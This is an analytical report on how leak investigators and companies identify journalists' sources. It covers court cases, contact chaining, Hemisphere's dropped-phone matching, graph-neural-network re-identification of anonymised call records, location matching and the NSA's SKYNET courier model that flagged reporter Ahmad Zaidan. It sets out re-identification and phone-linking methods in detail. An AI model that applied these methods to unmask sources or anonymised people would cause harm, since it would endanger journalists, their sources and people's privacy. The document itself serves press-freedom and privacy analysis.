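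The indictment charged Wolfe only with lying to the FBI about his contacts with journalists. Once he had denied the contacts, prosecutors did not need to prove what he had told the journalists. The indictment described phone calls, meetings and hundreds of text messages, and quoted Signal conversations that agents probably found on his phone. He received two months in prison. Neither EFF nor The Intercept reports any use of machine learning in the case.

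In the case of Natalie Edwards, a senior official at the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, the FBI collected contact records in real time. BuzzFeed News had published articles based on confidential reports of suspicious bank transactions. The FBI obtained a pen register order, which let it record who a phone communicated with and when, but not what was said. According to the filings, Edwards and a journalist exchanged 70 encrypted messages on 1 August 2018, hours after the order took effect and the day after one of the articles appeared, and 541 messages the next day.

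The filings don't name the messaging app, and Signal's founder said it wasn't Signal. According to The Intercept, the app's operator most likely supplied the data. Agents later searched Edwards and seized a flash drive containing 24,000 files and her phone, on which they could read the messages. She pleaded guilty in 2020 and received a six-month sentence.

Counting messages does not require machine learning, and the filings do not describe any. But the FBI must already have suspected Edwards when it obtained an order for her phone, and The Intercept's account does not explain what first led investigators to her.

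### Aurelio Perez-Lugones and Hannah Natanson

The search of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson's home in January 2026 arose from a case against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, an IT specialist for a government contractor. To justify the search, an FBI agent matched Perez-Lugones's activity on classified systems with five articles that Natanson co-wrote (Johnson, 2026, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*).

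| What Perez-Lugones allegedly did | When the *Post* published the information | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Printed screenshots of a report on 28 October 2025 | 31 October | 3 days |
| Printed a summary of intelligence reports on 5 November | 11 November | 6 days |
| Printed a report on 4 December | 8 December | 4 days |
| Viewed a report on 5 January 2026 | 6 January | 1 day |
| Viewed a report on 8 January | 9 January | 1 day |

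Perez-Lugones maintained computer systems, and according to the affidavit his duties did not include reading any of this material. That removes the most obvious innocent explanation for the dates, which is that he opened the reports as part of his job. The same dates would prove little against an analyst who read such reports every day, since the analyst would also have opened them shortly before publication.

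The bullet points the *Post* quoted are more specific evidence than any date. Perez-Lugones had cropped his October screenshot so that one of the report's four bullet points was illegible, and the *Post* quoted the other three. A reporter who had the complete report and left out one bullet point at random would have had a one-in-four chance of omitting the same one.

Investigators could see the cropping because his employer retrieved copies of the pages he had printed. He had pasted the screenshots into a Word file with the default name "Document1", so an ordinary print log would have shown nothing unusual. The Intercept's *FBI’s Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) notes that some commercial print-management software keeps an image of every page. Because such an archive holds the content of each page, disguising the metadata with a generic filename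 did not hide what he had printed.

Evidence of contact with Natanson came last, after nearly four weeks of surveillance. FBI agents followed Perez-Lugones every day from 12 December to 8 January, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and for most of that time a camera also recorded his home. They did not see him meet Natanson. On 8 January they stopped him outside his home, and he agreed to unlock his phone. It contained a Signal chat with her in which messages were set to delete after one day.

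A grand jury indicted him on 22 January on charges including five counts of transmitting national defence information, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). The Intercept writes that the printer pointed investigators towards him. It may have, but the affidavit does not identify what first drew their attention, and it does not mention machine learning.

### A list of readers

In the case closest to the agency example, from October 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, and accused him of passing information from five classified reports to a journalist he was dating. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) identifies a newsletter with a matching post as Aída Chávez's Substack newsletter.

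Investigators compared the people who had opened the reports with the people who had read the newsletter at work. At most six people had visited the newsletter from the secure facility between March and October. Brinksman was the only person they identified who had opened all five reports and all five articles containing their contents. The FBI needed none of the journalist's own records for this step, because it used visits to her website from a government building in place of a contact list.

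The fact that Brinksman read the articles does little to single him out, because people tend to read what their partners write. The stronger evidence is that he allegedly opened five reports unrelated to his work.

The phone evidence has a similar problem. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA contractor suspected of leaking confidential Israel, Iran intelligence* recounts that Brinksman allegedly entered the building, opened a report, left and phoned the journalist, who published soon afterwards. According to Gosztola (2026), in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, call records showed more than 800 calls or attempted calls between the two in 2026. That is almost three a day. If the calls fell at random, more than 90 percent of days would have had at least one, so a call on the day he opened a report would be likely anyway. The call would be stronger evidence if he rarely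 left work to phone her on other days.

Brinksman's lawyer asked about this at a hearing on 27 October. According to Poulson (2026), in *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of “fact-based evidence”*, an FBI agent on the case could not tell the court whether the two had called each other more or less often on the days of the alleged leaks, or whether the articles had more than one source. The judge criticised the lack of "fact-based evidence" for the prosecution's claims and granted Brinksman conditional release. The charges remain unproven. Accounts of the affidavit describe database logs, building records, phone records and emails, but do not mention machine learning.

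### ByteDance and the journalists' locations

A company can make the same kind of comparison without going to court if reporters use its products. In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, admitted that employees had obtained data from journalists' TikTok accounts while trying to find out who was leaking to the press. Those affected included Emily Baker-White, who had reported on the company for BuzzFeed News and then *Forbes*, and Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times*. The employees compared the journalists' IP addresses, which give a rough location, with those of ByteDance staff to see whether any staff had been in the same place as the journalists.

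ByteDance said that the effort failed to find the leakers and that the people responsible no longer worked there. The failure isn't surprising, because a reporter on a café's wifi and a source on a mobile network can appear to be in different places while sitting at the same table. Hundreds of strangers in one office building may also share an IP address. More precise location data would have made the method much more dangerous. ByteDance did not mention machine learning in its account, which comes from an internal inquiry and not a court record.

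### How much of the danger needs machine learning

Court filings don't give the complete history of an investigation. Johnson warns in the affidavit that it "does not set forth all my knowledge", and prosecutors have no reason to describe a tool whose output they don't need in court. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) states that the Brinksman case began with a referral from the CIA, but does not explain what prompted the referral. Automated monitoring of staff could have produced the first suspicion in that case or in the Perez-Lugones case, but nothing public establishes that it did.

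Sophisticated software can also provide ordinary evidence, such as a log of a user's searches. John Fry, an official at the US tax agency, searched a database run by Palantir, a data-analysis company, for reports on Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen. Court filings cited the database's record that he had searched for Cohen at 2:54 p.m. on 4 May 2018 and downloaded five reports. They also cited his phone records, which included a 42-minute call to a journalist.

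An employee who opens files under their own name and contacts a reporter from their own phone or email account therefore faces most of the danger even without machine learning. The Intercept found that the main evidence against sources usually came from things they did before they contacted the media, or even before they decided to leak. Newsrooms can improve how they communicate with sources, but this doesn't remove evidence already recorded, such as a name in a print log.

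These cases can't show how often the method works, because leak investigations that don't identify anyone rarely reach a court. A match can also be wrong, as it probably was for the congressional staffer in the 2017 leak investigations.

Machine learning is more useful when comparing the two lists doesn't identify the source. If nobody knows which document leaked, language models might search internal files for the origin of a published passage. If 93 colleagues have all read the same three reports, software could look for differences in how they behaved. A source who buys a new phone before calling the reporter won't appear on the contact list under their own name, but they may keep calling the same friends and relatives, which could allow software to link the phone to them.

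## Recognising a person by their pattern of contacts

Investigators who have only the number of a source's new phone can try to identify the source by checking who else that phone contacted. They can also start from a known phone that has gone silent and look for the one that replaced it. Both searches use the interaction graph, the record of who contacted whom, and become much harder if everyone's numbers have changed.

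### Contact chaining

Contact chaining starts from one phone, the seed, and follows its contacts one hop at a time. If every phone has *c* contacts that the search has not yet reached, *h* hops lead to *c*ʰ phones. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US government watchdog, assumed 75 contacts per phone in an example quoted by the national-security blog emptywheel in *PCLOB estimates 120 million phone numbers in corporate store* (2014). A presidential review board assumed 100, according to the US broadcaster PBS.

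| Hops from the seed | Phones reached with 75 new contacts each | Phones reached with 100 new contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,625 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 421,875 | 1,000,000 |

Both boards were examining an NSA programme that traced chains of contacts outward from phone numbers with suspected links to terrorism. President Obama cut the limit from three hops to two in 2014, and Congress put the two-hop limit into law the next year. Even with that limit, 14 court orders in 2018 gave the government 434 million call records covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to a later report by the PCLOB. That is about 1.4 million numbers per order, far more than either example would suggest, partly because an order could run for up to 180 days.

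Hubs, which are phone numbers that a huge number of people call, probably explain much of the rest. Two strangers are two hops apart if both have phoned FedEx. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), an analysis of volunteers' phone records, estimated that three hops from a starting number would usually reach most of the participants. The volunteers were not representative of American phone users, so the exact share means little, but any phone network has hubs.

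Being two hops from a reporter is very weak evidence. A reporter with 300 contacts, each of whom has 75 others, is two hops from as many as 22,500 phones. In a mid-sized city, some of those phones would belong to water agency employees by chance. Chaining is more useful for collecting the records around an unnamed phone.

Those records can reveal personal details about a phone's owner before anyone knows the owner's name. In a 2016 study by Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford, one participant had called a cardiologist, a drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this person probably had an irregular heartbeat (Price, 2016, *New research from Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*). If 40 employees had opened the lead report and one was known to have a heart condition, the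 same calls from an unnamed phone might be enough to identify that person.

### Matching a new phone by the people it calls

The US phone company AT&T needed to recognise customers it had disconnected for fraud, who might open new accounts under stolen names. In *Communities of Interest*, Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001) ignored the name and address on the new account and compared the numbers called from it with those called from the old one.

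For most uses they kept only the nine outgoing and nine incoming contacts that each account used most heavily. Recent calls counted for more. With one of their settings, a call lost 15 percent of its weight each day, so less than 1 percent was left after a month. They then looked for contacts that the two accounts shared, and gave more importance to numbers that few other people called.

Suppose the engineer gets a new phone and uses it to call FedEx, her mother and her dentist. The call to FedEx doesn't help identify her, because so many people call FedEx. But if only 12 phones ever call her mother, the new phone probably belongs to someone in a small circle, and few people in that circle use the same dentist. The most likely false matches are relatives and colleagues, such as a brother who also uses that dentist, because they share contacts with her.

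AT&T used this method on real accounts, so its error rate is unusually informative. In *Building an Effective Representation for Dynamic Networks*, Hill, Agarwal and colleagues (2005) examined 412 pairs of old and new accounts that the system had flagged in one week of November 2004. Fraud experts confirmed 217 of the new accounts, or 53 percent, as fraudulent. The experts also considered the shared contacts, so their verdicts were not an independent test of the method. A lead that is right half the time is very useful to a fraud department, but in a leak investigation it could cause the FBI to question an innocent colleague.

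US police have used a similar service to find people who switched phones. *Los Angeles Hemisphere*, a set of law-enforcement slides from 2013, describes a database of call records that passed through AT&T's equipment, which went back to 1987 and grew by four billion records a day. For a "dropped phone" request, analysts graded the calls that phones had in common, checked the date ranges and ranked possible replacements by probability. In 2012 and 2013, 106 of the 152 requests from one region were for dropped phones.

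In the ACLU's example of why this works, Alice calls Bob twice a day and Carol every Sunday, and she will probably keep doing so on a new phone. Hemisphere could also find other phones that someone was using alongside a known one. EFF notes that the phone it finds might belong to an associate with similar calling patterns, which is the problem with the engineer's brother.

The successes listed in the slides involve drug dealing, robbery, murder and bomb threats, and none concerns a journalist's source. Court files would be unlikely to reveal such a case, because police were instructed in the slides never to mention Hemisphere in official documents and to obtain the relevant records again from the phone company, so that the case file would cite those instead. The programme continued under the name Data Analytical Services and offered two-hop searches, according to the *DEA Hemisphere Fact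 Sheet* (2023) from EPIC, a US privacy group.

The FBI has also asked several phone companies for this kind of analysis of their customers' "communities of interest", according to CITP Blog's *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, which cites government documents studied by *The New York Times*. Verizon replied that it had no such technology.

This depends on the old and new phones having contacts in common. If a source keeps her usual phone for family and friends and uses a second one only to call a reporter, there is almost no overlap to detect.

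### When every number has changed

In a phone company's own records, the engineer's mother has the same number from month to month, so counting shared contacts is often enough to recognise the engineer. This doesn't work if the company replaces every number with a random code and changes the codes from one period to the next, as companies do to keep or share records without names. Anyone looking for the engineer in both March and April then has to recognise her by the pattern and timing of her contacts.

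The shape of a network alone can identify some people. In 2009 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched an anonymised Twitter network to Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They started from a few people they could recognise in both and worked outward by comparing who was connected to whom. They re-identified about a third of the people known to have accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12 percent.

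Creţu and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which the two sets of records come from different periods and share no codes. Their data covered 43,606 subscribers of one mobile carrier over 35 consecutive weeks. They treated the first 15 weeks as the dataset without names. They drew what an attacker might know about a target, usually a single week of records, from the other 20 weeks.

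They first drew a separate graph around each person for each week. A one-hop graph contains only the person's own calls and texts. A two-hop graph adds the calls and texts of that person's contacts.

The next step was to turn the records into behavioural features, which are measurements such as how many people someone texts, or what share of their contacts accounts for 80 percent of their interactions. With one-hop data, the model used only the target's own habits, as do behavioural classifiers that ignore who is linked to whom. With two-hop data, it also used the habits of the target's contacts.

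These features were then combined by a graph attention network, a neural network that takes a weighted average over a person's contacts and learns during training how much weight to give each one. Suppose the engineer has two contacts, who made 10 and 30 calls that week. A plain average is 20, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 14. The network combines such averages with the engineer's own features to produce her embedding for the week.

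The researchers trained the network on two samples from one person and one from another, using a triplet loss:

max(0, d(h, h⁺) − d(h, h⁻) + λ)

Here h is the engineer's embedding for one week, h⁺ is hers for another week, and h⁻ is somebody else's. The function d measures the distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero only if h is closer to h⁺ than to h⁻ by at least the margin λ.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and her two weeks are 0.3 apart. If the other person is 0.9 away, the sum is 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.4, so the loss is zero and the network needs no adjustment. If the other person is only 0.4 away, the loss is 0.1, and training adjusts the network to pull her two weeks together and push the other person away. Without the margin, the network could give everyone the same embedding and still have a loss of zero.

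The researchers then checked how high the right person came when they ranked everyone by distance from the target.

| Result with a one-week gap | Direct contacts only | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person ranked first | 14.7% | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Right person in the top 10 | 34.7% | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| Right person in the top 100 | 61.9% | 92.4% | 94.6% |

A random guess would be right one time in 43,606. Most of the improvement came from adding the second hop, which makes hiding harder because the engineer could change when and how often she calls people, but she can't easily change how her mother and friends use their phones.

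People's contact patterns were stable enough that, after 20 weeks, the model still ranked the right person first 24.3 percent of the time with two-hop data and 5.8 percent with direct contacts only. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the model relied on people's weekly routines. Giving the attacker 16 weeks of records about the target instead of one week raised the two-hop result to 66 percent.

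Some people were much easier to identify than others. The model picked out 38.4 percent of subscribers more often than it would have if its successes had been spread randomly. People who had many interactions, or who interacted often with each contact, tended to be easier to identify. Call length made no clear difference.

For a source, the top-100 result may matter more than the 52.4 percent. Suppose the 40 employees who opened the lead report are all among the 43,606 subscribers, and the model returns 100 candidates for an unnamed phone. The expected number of uninvolved people on both lists is about 100 × 40 / 43,606, or 0.09. A candidate list far too long to identify anyone by itself could therefore point to one employee when combined with the list of who opened the report, much as comparing access logs with contact records does.

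### Applying the result to a second phone

In the experiment, the target was always in the dataset. An investigator trying to identify the owner of an unnamed phone usually can't be sure of that. If there is a 30 percent chance that the owner is in the data, the top candidate is right only about 16 percent of the time.

The investigator could reject matches that are not close enough, but many false matches could remain. Creţu and colleagues also tested how well a distance cutoff can tell apart pairs of graphs from the same person and pairs from different people. One cutoff accepted 99 percent of the true pairs and 5 percent of the false ones. With 43,605 other subscribers, that 5 percent is about 2,180 people. A method from 2014 accepted 36 percent of the true pairs at the same false positive rate, but ranked the right person first only 0.3 percent of the time.

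The bigger problem is that the experiment compared records from the same subscriptions in different weeks, when most people were presumably living as usual, and did not involve second phones. Creţu and colleagues suggest that the attack could identify a phone by its messaging pattern, and that the attacker could be a law-enforcement agency. Both ideas are plausible, but applying the result to a source's second phone is still an inference.

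How plausible this is depends on how the source uses the phone. If the engineer replaces her only phone and keeps calling everyone as before, her pattern should carry over fairly well, though a phone company could probably find her just by counting shared contacts. If she uses a second phone only to text one reporter, its single contact and few interactions will look nothing like the pattern on her usual phone. The model is most relevant between these extremes, for example if she uses both phones for ordinary life but the investigator has only coded records.

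The investigator also needs a lot of data. A reporter's call list shows only the second phone's link to the reporter. Building that phone's two-hop graph would require its full records and those of everyone it contacted.

The evidence that people keep the same contacts may also be weaker for those who change phones. *Temporal social network modeling of mobile connectivity data with graph neural networks*, from December 2025, notes that relationships with close friends and family tend to be stable. The study used phone records from 2007 to 2009 to model contacts over time, without trying to re-identify anyone. The researchers had to exclude people who lacked a consistent identifier from year to year, which they acknowledged could have made the network look more stable. The records also predate the widespread use of messaging apps, so a carrier today sees fewer of a person's conversations,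 while the company behind an app may see many more.

### Larger populations and smaller ones

Finding one person among 43,606 is easier than finding one among 40 million, because a larger population contains more people with similar patterns. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) worked out how quickly accuracy falls as the population grows. They measured accuracy as the share of people a method identifies correctly, which they call correctness.

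For fixed facts such as age and postcode, correctness follows from the sizes of the anonymity sets. Someone in a set of four has a one in four chance of being picked correctly, so

κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/(size of each person's set)

where κ is correctness, n is the number of people and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose ten people fall into sets of one, four and five. Each set contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so κ is 3/10, or 30 percent.

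Rocher and colleagues used two quantities to predict κ for larger populations. Entropy is the average amount of identifying information in bits, and tail complexity describes how much of the population has rare patterns. Adding up bits, as in the comparison of access logs, can be misleading without accounting for tail complexity. With 40 bits of entropy, the model predicts correctness of 45 to 99 percent for the whole world's population, depending on tail complexity.

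They then applied the model to Creţu and colleagues' results for direct contacts. Accuracy was very high in small groups but dropped quickly once the population exceeded roughly 100 to 1,000 people. It dropped similarly for recognising authors by their writing style. Accuracy fell far less for face recognition, and the model predicted that one system could correctly identify 62 percent of all humans from a single photograph.

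Someone probably could not search a whole country for a source using only the pattern of the source's direct contacts. It is less clear whether they could do so with two-hop data. Creţu and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slowly as the dataset grew, but they could not test more than their 43,606 subscribers. Rocher and colleagues included the two-hop results in their data, but their published worldwide forecast covers only direct contacts. Forecasts for populations much larger than the one measured are also rough. For machine-learning methods, the typical error was about 10 percentage points when the population was ten times larger, and 23 points when it was a thousand times larger.

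People can also be identifiable from other kinds of behaviour in larger groups. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) tested whether changing the codes on household electricity readings protects people from being identified. Identification accuracy fell by 20.3 percent when the population grew from 1,000 to 10,000, but by only another 6.4 percent when it grew to 20,000. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) found a similarly slow decline for location and grocery-shopping data.

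Leak investigators often don't have to search a whole country's population. Once access logs have narrowed the water agency's 2,000 employees to 40, even a pattern of direct contacts can work well. An investigator would still need ordinary phone records for the 40 employees, and a second phone that its owner had used in an ordinary way. But the poor results for large populations offer little reassurance when only a few people could have leaked the document.

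### Linking two phones by where they go

Location identifies people much more reliably than contacts do. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone locations of 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Some researchers replied that this would not hold in much larger datasets, and one estimated that only 1 percent of about 20 million people would be unique.

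In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested whether people remain identifiable in larger datasets, using three months of records from a million people. Each record gave the hour and the phone mast. With three known points, 98 percent of people were unique in a sample of 100,000, and 93 percent were unique among the full million. Using a model, they estimated that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million. They could prove only that four points would single out at least 22 percent, but with five points that minimum rose to 87 percent.

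Someone who is unique in a dataset can be identified only if the investigator already knows some of the places where they were. If a source has two phones, the one in her own name can reveal those places. If she carries both phones switched on, they will keep appearing near the same masts at the same hours, even if they have no contacts in common. An investigator with a carrier's location records could search for such pairs.

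The percentages come from points chosen at random from a person's whole record, including evenings, weekends and trips. They would be much lower for points that many people share. If the engineer turned on the second phone only at her desk during office hours, its locations would match those of hundreds of colleagues' phones as well as her own.

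## Scoring whole populations for suspicious behaviour

A government can have a model score everyone in a country by how closely they resemble some group of interest, then investigate the people with the highest scores. It doesn't need a lead to do this, whereas linking a source's two phones requires a known person to start from, and comparing lists requires a leaked file or a reporter's number.

A model that scores everyone for suspicious behaviour can flag a reporter nobody was investigating, and then lead investigators to the people that reporter meets. A search that begins with one reporter's calls reaches only people connected to that reporter. The model also makes many more mistakes than such a search, because almost everyone it scores is innocent.

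### The SKYNET test

The best-documented example is SKYNET, a programme in which the NSA analysed phone metadata from Pakistan. Edward Snowden leaked two presentations about it. The first, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes a test of whether machine learning could find couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. According to The Intercept, calling patterns had already helped the CIA follow one courier to Osama bin Laden's hiding place.

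The analysts scanned about 55 million selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers and SIM card numbers. They chose selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each one they calculated 80 features of how its owner travelled and used the phone, such as how many phone masts it had connected to.

They had only seven known couriers to learn from. They trained the model on six, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. Each test therefore used a courier the model had not seen, so memorisation could not inflate the results.

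Their first method averaged the couriers' features and ranked everyone by distance from that average. To catch half of the couriers, the method had to flag 20 percent of ordinary selectors, which would be 11 million of the 55 million.

A random forest did much better. It combines the answers of many decision trees into one score. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, the first question might be whether a phone used more than 30 masts in a week and, if it did, the next might be whether it received more calls than it made. Training determines the questions and the cutoffs, and each tree is trained on a random part of the data.

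The forest learned to tell the couriers from 100,000 randomly chosen selectors, which the analysts assumed did not belong to couriers. They then added more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers in those reports that had "interesting" travel patterns.

| Method | False positive rate when it misses half the couriers | Existing surveillance targets among the 500 highest scores |
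|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | – |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports added | 0.008% | 21 |

The 21 existing targets are about 33 times as many as chance would produce, so the forest had clearly learned something. But a surveillance target is not necessarily a courier. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included people with alleged links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The count may also be too high, because the slides don't specify whether the analysts removed the added training examples before counting. Those examples were numbers that appeared in intelligence reports, and an agency is likely to be watching the numbers in its reports already.

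In the slides, the analysts also reported a "mean reciprocal rank" of about 1/10. Each courier scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/5 for fifth, and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores. A result of 1/10 therefore does not mean that a typical courier came tenth. One courier in second place and another in fifth would be enough to produce that average for all seven, even if the other five were thousands of places down. At a false positive rate of 0.18 percent, about 180 of the 100,000 ordinary selectors scored higher than the courier in the middle of the group.

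Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made a stronger criticism in Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). He objected that the results would be worthless if the analysts had tested the model on the same records they used to train it. They avoided this with the couriers by leaving each one out of the training data when testing the model on it, but it is less clear what they did with the 100,000 ordinary selectors. If the model had been trained on those phones as non-couriers, it would rarely flag them, and it would raise more false alarms among phones outside the training data.

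Ball also told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. Adding numbers from intelligence reports gave the model more but less reliable examples. Verhelst and colleagues warn about a similar remedy, training on people from government watch lists, because officials have wrongly labelled many people on those lists as threats.

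### How many flagged people would be couriers

A false positive rate of 0.008 percent sounds tiny, but 0.008 percent of 55 million is 4,400. The share of flagged selectors that really belong to couriers is

share = (K × s) / (K × s + (N − K) × f)

where N is the number of selectors, K is the number that belong to couriers, s is the share of couriers the model catches and f is the false positive rate. If 100 couriers existed, each with one phone, and the model caught half of them, the share would be 50 / (50 + 4,400), or about 1.1 percent. The other 98.9 percent of flagged phones would belong to someone else.

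The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were, but the result is poor for any plausible number.

| Couriers in the population | Couriers caught | Share of flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.18% | Share of flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Half of the flagged phones would have belonged to couriers if Pakistan had had 8,800 couriers. With 100 couriers, the model would have needed a false positive rate of about one in 1.1 million to reach the same proportion, and the NSA's best rate was 88 times higher than that.

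The figure of 4,400 false alarms is rough. The analysts measured the false positive rate on 100,000 selectors, and 0.008 percent of those is only eight phones. A model that averages anywhere from about 3.5 to 16 false alarms per 100,000 selectors could have produced eight by chance. In the full population, that range would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms. The miss rate is also uncertain, because with only seven couriers, finding or missing one changes it by 14 percentage points.

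Verhelst and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a system that is 99.9 percent accurate makes 10,000 errors in a population of 10 million. Overall accuracy is nearly useless when the group being sought is this rare. If there were 100 couriers in Pakistan, a program that flagged no phones there would miss all of them and still be more than 99.999 percent accurate.

The base rate would be even lower in a search for a journalist's source, since one leak often has only one source. Suppose a state with 10 million phones had a model that detected sources as accurately as the NSA's forest detected couriers. The model would flag about 800 innocent people and have a 50 percent chance of flagging the source. Each flagged person would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being the source.

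The same scores would be much more dangerous alongside a short list, such as the 40 water agency employees who opened the lead report, because an error rate measured on the general population can be badly wrong for the people an investigator cares about. If the model flagged innocent employees at the general rate of 0.008 percent, it would be expected to flag only 0.003 of them, so one flagged name would look almost conclusive. But the 40 might include a press officer who phones reporters all day and a manager who often travels to meet them. If the false positive rate among these employees were 5 percent, the model would flag about two innocent people, and a flagged employee would have only about a one in five chance of being the source.

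### Why a reporter looked like a courier

SKYNET produced a real example of this problem. One slide identifies "the highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore" as probably belonging to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slides do not give Zaidan's overall rank, but many retellings leave out the two cities and call him the highest scorer in the whole country.

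The slide also labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. The presentation contains no evidence for the first two labels. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation, and that his job required interviewing key people in the region. He said that inferring membership from a journalist's contacts, call logs or sources was "an absurd distortion of the truth".

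Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden in person and received several of his taped messages. A reporter who wants such material has to travel to where militants are, often for short visits, and deal with people who are careful about phones. A courier does much the same, and phone records show the journeys and calls but not the reasons for them.

Zaidan could have scored highly without phoning any terrorists, just by moving around and using his phone in the same way as a courier. The analysts wrote that their test did not use "any call chaining techniques from known selectors", so his score did not come from tracing the calls of a known suspect.

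The training data probably made the confusion worse. If 50 reporters in Pakistan regularly met militants, a random sample of 100,000 selectors out of 55 million would include an average of 0.09 of them. The forest therefore probably had no examples from which to learn to tell a courier from a reporter. It could have a very low false positive rate among Pakistanis in general and still flag nearly every reporter who covered al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that by this standard "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect".

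A reporter's precautions can look suspicious too. The second presentation, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), covers the wider programme and lists behaviours that analysts looked for, including frequently switching off a phone, swapping SIM cards or handsets, and using a phone only for incoming calls. Journalists may do any of these to protect a source.

Once the programme had picked out a possible courier, analysts looked for the people that person met. The second presentation describes checking which phones were near the same mast at the same time, which ones travelled together, and whom the traveller called on arrival. Analysts then repeated the procedure with the phones they found. Unlike the courier test, this wider programme considered whether someone was one or two hops from a suspect.

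If analysts applied these steps to a reporter, their results would include the phones of confidential sources, even sources who had nothing to do with al-Qaeda. Neither presentation shows that analysts did this to Zaidan. In a 2010 letter, Bin Laden warned that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera".

### Human review and the dispute over drone strikes

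Defenders of such systems can reply that analysts use a high score only to decide where to look next. Jim Treinen, a researcher at the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The second presentation partly supports this, as it lists the courier models as one of many signals and provides for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports.

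This is a good reply to anyone who treats the 1.1 percent as the system's final error rate. If 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, a random selector would have a one in 550,000 chance of being a courier's, while a flagged one would have a chance of about one in 89. That is far too low to justify an arrest, but the flagging would greatly narrow a search.

The further inquiry still intrudes on thousands of innocent people and on everyone they meet. It also corrects mistakes only if the reviewers have better information than the model and are willing to disagree with it. The NSA analysts knew that Zaidan worked for Al Jazeera but still presented his high score as a finding.

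They may already have had reason to suspect Zaidan. The slide gives his identification number from a US terrorism watch list of more than a million names. As The Intercept points out, the government therefore probably had a file on him before SKYNET flagged him. The score may have seemed to confirm the file, but if both were based on the same reporting trips, the score was not independent evidence.

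An agency can also review too little. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, a specialist in cybersecurity and AI, claimed that Israel had used AI to produce huge amounts of targeting information but that they "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to check it. The article also questions the accuracy of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. Kovar is an outsider, and the system was not built to find journalists' sources, but his comment is a reason not to assume that humans always check the output.

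Commentators disagree about whether the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score. Ars Technica suggested in 2016 that the algorithm may have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis as terrorists, possibly leading to their deaths. It cited an estimate that drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts that Martin Robbins of *The Guardian* challenged this account.

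The published documents do not show that SKYNET scores played a part in any strikes. The analysts called their results preliminary, and the courier slides do not mention strikes. An agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders would also have good reason to follow a courier instead of killing one. But Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which is strong evidence that phone records played a part in some strikes, though not that SKYNET scores did. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the information.

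In 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five aerial attacks in Syria, sued the US government because they believed it had put them on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claim the next year, finding that he had only speculated about a link between SKYNET and such a list and had not identified anyone flagged by SKYNET whom the United States had then targeted. Kareem's claim survived at first, but an appeals court dismissed it in January 2021 for lack of standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Neither decision found that the government had used the scores safely or that it had misused them.

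### Systems for tracking journalists in China

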